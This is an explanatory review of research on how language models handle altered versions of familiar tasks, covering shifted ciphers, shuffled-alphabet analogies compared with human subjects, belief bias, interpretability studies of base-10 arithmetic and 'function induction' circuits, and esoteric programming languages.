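Token counts and response times are safest for comparing two tasks within one model. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.3 was the slowest of five models and the least accurate on the problems with the smallest alphabet steps. It took 63.8 seconds per problem and got 58.67% right, so its extra time did not indicate better reasoning.

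### Estimating frequency when training data are secret

OpenAI did not release GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues had to use substitutes. They counted how often different cipher shifts and sorting orders appeared in C4, a public collection of text, and how often versions of Pig Latin appeared in both C4 and the Pile, another public collection. To estimate how likely an answer was, they used the probability that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gave it.

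These substitutes are good enough to show that one task is 100 times more common than another, but not to rank tasks of similar frequency. In C4, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained relatively more tutorials and fewer forum posts than C4. Small shifts may also just be easier.

Counting mentions of a task can also miss examples of it. A web page may list numbers in ascending order without using the words "ascending order". Developers may also train reasoning models on practice problems that never appeared on the web, so web counts probably predict their success less accurately than GPT-4's.

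Even exact counts of how often a task appears in training text would leave it uncertain whether frequency causes success. Common tasks tend to be simpler and to come with clearer explanations, and they may also appear more often in later training. The well-matched pairs make it unlikely that simplicity explains the whole effect, but only an experiment that trained otherwise identical models on different amounts of a task could isolate frequency. A link with frequency also doesn't show that a model has memorised answers, because more training examples can also improve a general procedure.

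Models may also fail on unusual text for reasons unrelated to its frequency. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy long strings, such as sequences of 0s and 1s. Such strings are rare in ordinary text, but accuracy fell as they became more repetitive, which suggests that the models failed because they lost track of their position among similar passages, rather than because the answers were improbable. Extra training on copying did not fix the problem in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues attribute it to how models represent each token's position, and small models copied much better after the researchers changed that design.

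### Newer reasoning models

On likely words, OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, decodes rare shifts almost as accurately as common ones. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested it on 25 words for each of the 25 shifts, at three levels of reasoning effort. When simply asked to reason step by step, it was between 93.6% and 98.4% accurate. At 98.4%, it made ten mistakes in 625 attempts. Even if all ten had involved the same shift, it would still have decoded 15 of that shift's 25 words, so it can't have failed on most rare shifts as GPT-4 did in 2023.

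Models without reasoning training did worse on the same test. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o averaged 79.5% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44.2%. Chen and colleagues also had models write general instructions for the task before solving it. For the largest models without reasoning training, this helped most on the less common shifts, perhaps because the instructions covered what to do at the end of the alphabet.

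However, Chen and colleagues used only the most likely words, and o1 had shown no clear gap on likely answers either. Their averages therefore don't show whether o3-mini has more trouble with rare shifts when the answer is unlikely. In *CipherBank* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and other models made many mistakes decoding names, which are often hard to guess from context. This hints that unlikely answers remained a problem for some reasoning models, though *CipherBank* was not a controlled test of answer probability.

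The 2024 test of o1 is still the strongest direct evidence that both effects can survive reasoning training, though much stronger models have since replaced o1. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can avoid the problem on tasks like these by running code. A short Python program decodes every shift equally well, whether or not the answer is a likely sentence.

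## The same altered puzzles given to people and models

Testing people on the same puzzles is one way to address the difficulty confound. If people do as well on a variant as on the original, but a model does much worse on the variant, the variant can't simply be harder for everyone. Wu and colleagues expected people to manage most of their variants but didn't test this. The best-studied comparison comes from a dispute about letter puzzles where both sides tested people as well as OpenAI's GPT models.

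The puzzles are analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and 57 students in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023). GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of letter puzzle. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that it could reason by analogy without any training on the task.

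### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that letter puzzles appear on web pages, so GPT-3 may have seen similar ones in training. They shuffled the alphabet and put the new order in the prompt. It begins with x y l k w b f z t n and ends with p d i c s e.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give an example that uses this alphabet. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what should p d i c change to? In the new order, n follows t, so the last letter again moves one place along. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would replace c with d and answer p d i d, a reversion error.

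Hodel and West also made the letters move two places instead of one. Each of 121 students attempted six ordinary puzzles, six with the larger step, and six with both the larger step and the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three sets. With both changes, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle. Its accuracy stayed higher only on the two types that involve deleting a repeated letter or putting letters in order, where the question already contains every letter of the answer.

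Webb had predicted that people would also find the new puzzles much harder, but the students did not. However, GPT-3's near-zero scores exaggerate the effect of the shuffled alphabet, because GPT-3 also lost accuracy when only the step size changed.

### When people also struggle

Lewis and Mitchell had begun a similar comparison in a shorter paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. In the full study, they made seven alphabets for each number of letters moved (2, 5, 10 or 20), and also built alphabets from symbols that aren't letters. They recruited 263 people online to solve 14 puzzles each, and gave the same puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

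On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed about the same in every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. A comprehension check suggests GPT-4 understood the new alphabets. It always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly 97% of the time even where letters had moved.

Harder puzzles add more differences between the example and the question. For instance, each letter may appear twice, so the solver must change i i j j k k l l to i i j j k k m m. Other puzzles reverse the order or put an x between the letters. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over all the alphabets.

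| Added differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

People were 27 points ahead of the best model on the simplest puzzles but less than 3 points ahead on puzzles with one added difference. The second comparison favors GPT-3 because its average leaves out the symbol alphabets, where people's accuracy also dropped substantially. So people handled strange alphabets well only on easy puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, changing the alphabet made little difference to scores, perhaps because they were already so low.

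People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. In a sample of wrong answers, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors followed another defensible rule, such as replacing the last letter with e because the example ended in e, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet, a mistake very few people made.

### Children, symbols and number grids

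In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. They used easy puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Group | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
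| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points above the children with the ordinary alphabet and 19 points below them with symbols. Neither a general difference in ability nor a difference in difficulty that affects everyone equally can explain this reversal.

However, the researchers used only five basic puzzles per alphabet and limited the models to ten tokens per answer. This left the models no room to write out their steps, while the people could take time to think.

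The researchers also asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble following an alphabet's order doesn't easily explain its 22-point drop on the analogies. Llama did badly with symbols on both tasks, so this trouble may explain its poor results on the symbol analogies.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered number puzzles. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* had found that GPT-3 did well on three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the bottom-right cell. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated this result with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell to a random position, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%.

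A simple way to use the human scores is to subtract the human gap from the model's:

(81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1) = 38.9 points.

This excess gap is the part of GPT-4's drop that isn't explained by a change in difficulty for people. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4 or the people, so unfamiliar symbols aren't always a problem. GPT-4 may do better with the usual layout because the missing number is the next thing to write, which suits a model trained to continue text.

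### Analogy or counting?

A variant can be harder for a model but not for people, for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made this objection to the shuffled alphabet in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new order. This requires precise counting along a list, which language models do badly.

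Psychologists call a skill like this an *auxiliary task demand*, meaning something a test requires but isn't intended to measure. If a model infers the right rule with probability a and, independently, finds the right letter with probability c, it solves a × c of the puzzles. A model with a = 0.9 and c = 0.3 will score 27%, and so will one with a = 0.3 and c = 0.9, even though only the first is good at analogies.

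To separate the two, Webb, Holyoak and Lu used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In the journal version of their reply (2025), they report that GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without code. When it could run code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 196 people. The same code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from running code, not from other differences between the versions. A chain of thought helped less, and GPT-4 still scored below the people.

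They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, where the letters were at most two places apart in either direction. It was right 10.8% of the time, while random guessing among the possible distances would be right at least 20% of the time.

In one answer, GPT-4 used code to look up letter positions but inferred the rule itself. In the puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and k w b f has to change in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to find the positions of the letters, which were 12, 13, 14, 15 and then 12, 13, 14, 17. It worked out from these that the last letter moves two places, then used code again to find the letter two places after f, which is t.

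Its failures also fit the counting explanation. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 got nine of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. It used code to measure the step only in the puzzle it got right. In the other nine, it treated the step as one place.

Even with code, GPT-4 solved only 40 of 60 puzzles with a one-place step and 30 of 60 with a two-place step. It failed all 20 puzzles in which it had to replace a letter that broke a sequence, although 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

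Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that the puzzles require counting. Solving the example with p d i c only requires knowing which letter comes next, not that p is the 21st letter, and GPT-4 could identify the next letter almost perfectly. They add that letter puzzles were meant to study analogy without arithmetic, so turning letters into numbers avoids what the test was meant to measure.

The counting objection seems stronger when the step is two places than when it is one. A solver can find a one-place step by checking the next letter, but a two-place step takes at least some counting. The objection therefore applies more to Hodel and West's hardest puzzles than to Lewis and Mitchell's simplest ones. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the empty cell in a number grid was in a different position.

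### What a tool can show about competence

The two sides also disagree about what a low score means. *Competence* is an underlying ability, and *performance* is how well someone does on a particular test. A child who understands subtraction but misreads the question has the competence but performs badly. Webb and colleagues argue that researchers should test models as carefully as they test young children and animals, and try to remove demands that hide the ability they want to measure.

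This argument could excuse any failure, since every test requires some skill besides the one it targets. A claim of hidden competence therefore needs independent evidence that the other skill is weak, and a demonstration that help with that skill alone restores performance. GPT-4's poor score on distances meets the first requirement. Code meets the second only if looking up positions is not part of making the analogy, which the two sides dispute.

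Whether needing a tool counts against a model's general competence depends on the question being asked. A user who wants the puzzle solved can treat the model and its code as one system, as developers do with coding agents. That system can handle alphabets it hasn't seen. Webb and colleagues got almost the same scores with a second shuffled alphabet as with the first, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

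The results with the tool are evidence against the idea that GPT-4 has a concept of "next" that it can apply directly to any ordering, because it did much better after it had turned the letters into numbers, whose order is very familiar. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion without being told to. This is a good reply to the charge that the model only retrieves answers, but it leaves open whether GPT-4 could have made the analogy in the new alphabet itself.

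The comparison with people is also uneven, because only the model had help. People would probably make fewer mistakes too if someone numbered the alphabet for them, so equal scores for GPT-4 with code and people without it are weak evidence of equal competence. The 2024 experiment with code also used only 120 puzzles, which gives GPT-4's overall score a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

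### People and unbelievable conclusions

People coped well with shuffled alphabets, but familiar content affects their reasoning too. For example, many people call the argument "all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers" valid because its conclusion is true. The conclusion doesn't follow, since things other than flowers could have petals.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a classic 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues. The table shows how often people called an argument valid.

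| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and models on the same new problems. They recruited 625 people and later 360 more, and gave each person no more than one question of each type so that nobody could improve with practice. The models included Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

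For one task, the researchers wrote groups of four arguments about the same three things. Each group covered every combination of valid or invalid logic with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. People and all the models were more accurate when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. GPT-4's lower accuracy in 2023 on the logic problems with false premises therefore resembles a pattern in people's reasoning.

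The effect depends on how hard the reasoning is. In an easier task, people and models completed statements such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…". Both were nearly always right, and whether the statement was true made no significant difference.

The hardest task was a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Most people choose D but pick 3 instead of 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. They do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

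Lampinen and colleagues asked people to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six, or about 17%. People did not do significantly better than that overall, but they did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. In the first group of participants, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.9 times as high for realistic rules, according to a regression in the preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). For a typical rule, this means a rise from about 6% correct to 15%. A 50 pence bonus for a correct answer did not clearly help. The slowest 15% of people beat chance, but only on realistic rules.

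The models generally did better than people on the card puzzle and, like people, were more accurate with realistic rules. A chain of thought could raise strong models' accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and depend on content in both people and models.

If so, a default-counterfactual gap isn't enough to show that a model can't reason, because by the same standard people couldn't reason either. But similar gaps may not come from similar processes. Models may have learned human mistakes from their training text, or both models and people may have adapted to a world in which believable conclusions are usually true. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The models' wrong answers to the card puzzle also followed a different pattern from people's.

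Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believable conclusions made people more willing to say "valid" but did not generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. So when belief and logic conflict, people's performance can suffer because they make more mistakes, even though their competence at detecting validity is unchanged.

The same may be true of some models. The preprint by Lampinen and colleagues describes a test in which Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, had to pick the valid conclusion from all the possible ones instead of judging a single argument. Chinchilla did far better than chance and showed relatively little bias.

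### Reasoning models on the shuffled alphabet

Some 2026 models do much better on the shuffled alphabet than the people in the earlier study. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* compares five of them on the test that Webb and colleagues used, with 600 puzzles for each step size. The paper does not describe giving the models code to run.

| Model | One-place step | Two-place step |
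|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Every model except GLM-5.3 beat the human average of 51.5% on puzzles with a two-place step. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the puzzles with a one-place step, even at low reasoning effort. GPT-4's difficulty with this alphabet, whether it came from counting or analogy, was therefore not a permanent limit of language models.

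The lowest scores may partly reflect how the researchers marked the answers. With a two-place step, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right when it had to replace a letter that broke a sequence, but it averaged about 75% on the other five types. GPT-4 with code had also failed this type of puzzle, mostly by following a different valid rule. The 2026 comparison has only one accepted answer per puzzle and doesn't analyse the errors, so it can't show whether Qwen did the same.

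This marking also makes the lead over people harder to interpret, because many of the "wrong" answers people gave in Lewis and Mitchell's study were defensible. The human scores come from online volunteers who were each paid $3 to solve six puzzles and may not have tried their hardest.

The newer models may also have been trained on the test, because Hodel and West's alphabet has been online since 2023 and Webb and colleagues published their puzzles too. The 2026 comparison uses one shuffled alphabet and no ordinary one, so it can't measure a default-counterfactual gap. But GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% with the shuffled alphabet, so its gap on these puzzles could be at most about 3 points.

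## What happens inside a model when the rule changes

Test scores can't show how a model handles a changed rule. A model could add in base 8 by carrying at eight or by finding the base-10 answer and then adjusting it, and both methods might get the same score. If a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the computation itself.

Researchers call the study of a model's internal workings *interpretability*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another, and *neurons* transform the information at each position. To find which parts cause an answer, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, save its internal activity on one, and paste some of it into the run on the other. If the answer changes, the part whose activity was pasted helps determine it. Researchers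 can also remove a part and see what the model can no longer do. Another method is to train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts a quantity, such as a number's last digit, from the model's internal activity. This method is weaker because it can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

### Digits in base 10

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Meta's Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. Most wrong answers would be near the right one if the model stored each number as a noisy quantity, so these errors look more like misread digits.

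Levy and Geva then trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes recovered every base-10 digit for 91 to 92% of the numbers held out from training, but in most other bases the figure was no more than about 20%. The base-10 result is more surprising for Llama, because its tokenizer turns each number up to 999 into a single token, so the input doesn't split 347 into 3, 4 and 7.

To test whether Llama uses the digits it represents internally, researchers changed one of them by five while the model computed sums such as 375 + 0. Changing the middle digit should turn the answer from 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected from a random replacement, and came close about half the time. Because it usually missed the exact number, the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

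Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that the calculation is also partly separate for each digit, with different groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one example, while the model is solving 347 + 231, the researchers replace the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. This changes only the last digit of the answer, from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

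### Adding by turning a dial

A digit has to wrap around, since 9 is followed by 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a representation suited to this in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. It places each number on several dials at once. On a dial with period T, the number a sits at the point

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)).

The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The dial with period 2 separates odd numbers from even, and the dial with period 10 gives the last digit. The models also place numbers along a straight line by size, and the line and the dials together form a kind of helix.

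Addition then amounts to turning the dials. On the ten-position dial, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72. That is position 2, the last digit of 12. The model stores coordinates instead of angles, but a trigonometric identity gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 7 and 5, this is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72 degrees.

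In GPT-J, the oldest of the three models, attention heads bring the two numbers to the position of the answer, neurons in the middle layers build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn that helix into text. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helix matters by replacing the model's real activity with an idealised helix, which worked nearly as well. They suspect that the neurons use the identity above but could not isolate that step. They also warn that models may combine several methods of addition.

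These dials suit only some bases. In base 9, the units digit of 7 + 2 is 0, which a dial with nine positions would give. A ten-position dial gives 9, the default base-10 answer. The other main dials, with periods 2, 5 and 100, don't wrap at nine either.

### Why different models learn the same periods

Models from different developers share these periods because they learn from text written in base 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. The same peaks appear in older word representations, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

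The pattern alone doesn't mean that a model has a usable dial. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a probe could read the last digit from it no better than chance. The same test on the transformer scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, numbers that shared a last digit were too scattered for the probe to separate them from the rest. Earlier studies had sometimes treated the peaks as proof of useful structure, but this result shows that they can't safely be read that way.

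Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to see what makes the dials usable. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer fitted the surrounding words, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping common numbers common, the score fell to chance, although the peaks remained. A model therefore seems to learn usable dials from the words and other numbers around each number.

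The transformer trained on ordinary text did not learn dials for every period. Probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance, so the last digit in base 9 was not easy to read off. (The probes looked only at how the model represents a number on its own, and later layers might work out the remainder in some other way.)

Nothing in the design of a transformer requires base 10. Fu and colleagues trained new models only on sums, and those trained in base 15 developed usable periods of 3, 5 and 15. Those trained in base 16 developed none of the expected periods. Fu and colleagues think this is because 16, unlike 10 or 15, is not the product of smaller numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, so the problem doesn't break into smaller independent ones.

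### When three plus three is seven

A model whose arithmetic is built around base 10 needs some way to depart from the usual answer when the rule changes. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced one such mechanism in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, using a simple variant of addition. The prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. A model can answer 6 by ordinary arithmetic or 7 by the new rule.

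Ye and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. All of them picked up the rule at least some of the time, and more examples always helped. Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples in these tests, so the models couldn't copy it.

The researchers then compared Google's Gemma 2 9B on two prompts, one with ordinary examples and one with the altered ones. By swapping activity between the two runs, they arrived at the following account:

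1. Early layers compute the ordinary sum. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model is on course to write 2.
2. The next token is 3 instead. A group of eight attention heads looks back from each example's answer to the equals sign before it and registers the mismatch.
3. At the last equals sign, after 3+3, a second group of six heads looks back at the answers in the examples, picks up the mismatch and adds "+1" to the computation.
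4. Four heads in the last two layers help to settle the output. Their role is less clear, and their combined effect favours the ordinary answer.

The best evidence concerns the six heads in the third step. With 16 examples, Gemma answered 86% of the altered sums correctly. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of those six heads with what they produce after ordinary examples, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads, out of the model's 672, made little difference.

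A second experiment shows that these heads carry the operation rather than the answers to particular sums. The researchers added the output of the six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt without addition, "2=2" followed by "3=", and this pushed the model from 3 towards 4. Each head contributes part of this effect. For instance, one raises the probability of the next number up, and another lowers the probability of the original number.

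The evidence for the first step is less direct. Ye and colleagues converted the activity at each layer into the answer it favoured. The runs with ordinary and altered examples looked similar until about layer 25 of 42 and then separated, as expected if the model adds first and corrects later.

The circuit resembles an already known one that uses *induction heads*. These heads help a model continue a repeated sequence, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. If a text contains "Llama 0", one head records that "0" followed "Llama". When "Llama" appears again, a later head uses that record to make "0" more likely. Ye and colleagues call their version *function induction* because its later heads retrieve an operation instead of a word.

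This account is incomplete because the heads the researchers identified reproduce 78% of the effect of the altered examples, or 89% with six more heads, and the study did not examine the neurons, which may carry out the final "+1". They found the same three groups of heads in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with some differences. In Llama 2, which got only 6% of the altered single-digit sums right, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding 2.

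It is also unclear how a model acquires the circuit. Ye and colleagues trained very small models on an equal mix of ordinary and off-by-one prompts. These models got about half of each kind right and never learned to tell from the examples which rule applied. Training on both rules was not enough, at least at that size, so Gemma's circuit may come from the much wider variety of text in its training data.

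### The same heads in ciphers and base 8

The six heads also matter for other tasks that change a familiar answer. Ye and colleagues tested addition with two added to each answer, multiple-choice questions with each answer moved forward one letter, a shift cipher for single letters, and addition in base 8. In every task, replacing the heads' output lowered accuracy on the variant and moved the model back towards the default answer. For the cipher with a shift of two, accuracy fell only to 36% until they also replaced the three weaker heads, which reduced it to zero. Gemma did the cipher reasonably well only for shifts of one or two places in either direction, three places forward, and 13 places, a shift common on internet forums.

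Base 8 is the most revealing case because the correction is not always the same. Suppose that a model adds two two-digit numbers as if they were in base 10 and gets s. The correct answer in base b, written with the usual place values, is

s + (10 − b)(k₀ + 10k₁),

where k₀ is 1 if the units column carries in base b and 0 if it doesn't, and k₁ is the same for the next column. In base 8, a carry from the units adds 2. For the base-9 sum 27 + 62, both columns carry, so the correction is 1 + 10 and the ordinary answer of 89 becomes 100.

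The arithmetic in the correction is easy, but determining when to apply it is hard because the model has to check whether each column reaches eight, which the ordinary sum doesn't always show. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma 100 times on each of three cases, each time giving it 32 solved examples and then one new sum. They chose sums where only the units column could carry.

| Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Digits to change | Correct changes | Base-10 answer kept |
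|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | None | 93 | 93 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | Units | 14 | 83 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | Both | 16 | 68 |

Gemma mostly kept the base-10 answer, which was right only for sums without a carry. For sums with a carry, most of its answers were reversion errors. It also changed the answer unnecessarily in 7 of the 100 sums without a carry. After the researchers replaced the output of the six heads, the model kept the base-10 answer in all 300 cases. Ye and colleagues warn that a model can get some base-8 sums right by a flawed method, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

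### The familiar answer plus a correction

Llama 3.1 8B does something similar with the calendar. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that to answer "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the names of the months in a circle, and a model could answer by moving six places around a circle of twelve.

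Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the model's internal activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, which the model then answered with 14. The model used the same few neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. When the researchers silenced 28 of them, 0.2% of the neurons in one layer, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%.

The model's errors fit a two-step process in which it adds the numbers, then converts the total to a month, weekday or hour. On questions that looked no more than one cycle ahead, most errors came when the answer had to wrap round to the start of the year, week or day. The model also got some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October". When its internal activity from these questions was copied into its processing of a sum, it produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases,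 the model had done the addition but failed to convert the total to the right month.

A model can therefore handle some changed rules by computing the familiar answer and correcting it. This is real transfer, because Gemma is unlikely to have seen many off-by-one sums in training and it used the same heads for numbers, letters and quiz answers. But the method depends on the default procedure. An error in the ordinary sum carries over to the variant, and if the model fails to apply the correction, it gives the default answer, which is a reversion error. This dependence may partly explain why, in the 2023 experiments, problems that were hard under the default rule also tended to be hard under the changed one.

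The correction is easiest when it is the same for every question, as with "+1", and when it is small. Gemma and Llama 3 8B both did worse as the amount added to each sum grew, although Gemma did well when the amount was exactly 10, perhaps because it processes numbers one digit at a time.

A correction is harder for a model when it depends on a condition, as in base 8, and longer sums add a condition for every column. Ye and colleagues suggest that Gemma may not be able to infer both a correction and the condition for using it before it writes an answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models are limited in what they can work out without writing down the steps. It tested models with up to 8 billion weights on short texts that gave three people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same years. When asked directly for the birth year of someone in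 the second group, no model reliably did better than one-in-three guessing. The second step in this task depends on the result of the first, whereas the "+1" correction is the same for every sum.

Under some rules, the model can't get the right answer by correcting the default one. If "+" means "×", then 2 + 3 should give 6 and 1 + 4 should give 4, but the ordinary sum is 5 both times. The product can't be recovered from the sum alone, so the model has to set the default procedure aside and work from the original numbers. This may be one reason swapped operators were so hard for the Qwen models, in addition to interference from the learned meaning of "+".

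### Larger models

Base-10 representations also appear in large models. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for each digit in Llama 3 70B too, but swapping the units group produced the intended answer only 24% of the time, compared with 51% in the 8B model. They also cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit.

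There is much less evidence about the correction. Ye and colleagues traced the circuit only in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Phi-4, which has 14 billion, they measured only accuracy. Feucht and colleagues studied a single model and don't assume that others work the same way. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle, so larger models may still use some form of function induction.

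A larger model could also handle conditions better, or have a separate procedure for a common base. GPT-4 got nearly every base-8 sum right after a few worked examples, so it must have had a more reliable method than Gemma's "+2", but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its weights to find out what it was.

All of these experiments also examined answers that models gave without writing out their steps. A model that writes out its steps doesn't need to start from the base-10 answer, so the results are a weaker guide to reasoning models of any size.

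## Unfamiliar programming languages, with and without tools

Wu and colleagues changed a single rule of Python when they numbered list positions from 1. An unfamiliar programming language changes nearly all the rules for writing a program, but not the problem the program has to solve. Sharma and Chopra tested models on such languages in *EsoLang-Bench* (March 2026), and the models failed almost completely. In June, a follow-up study gave most of the same problems to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. The best agent solved nearly all of them.

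### Eighty problems in five odd languages

The test has 80 short problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. Easy problems include repeating a line of text and adding two integers, and the hardest level includes converting Roman numerals. A program counts as correct only if its output exactly matches the expected output in six test cases.

The default language is Python, and the variants are five *esoteric languages*, invented as challenges or curiosities. The table shows how common each one is and the best score any model achieved in it without tools.

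| Language | How a program works | Public repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands move along a row of cells and change the numbers in them | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and the program can run through it in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Everything is a function applied to another function, with no variables | 25 | 1.2 |
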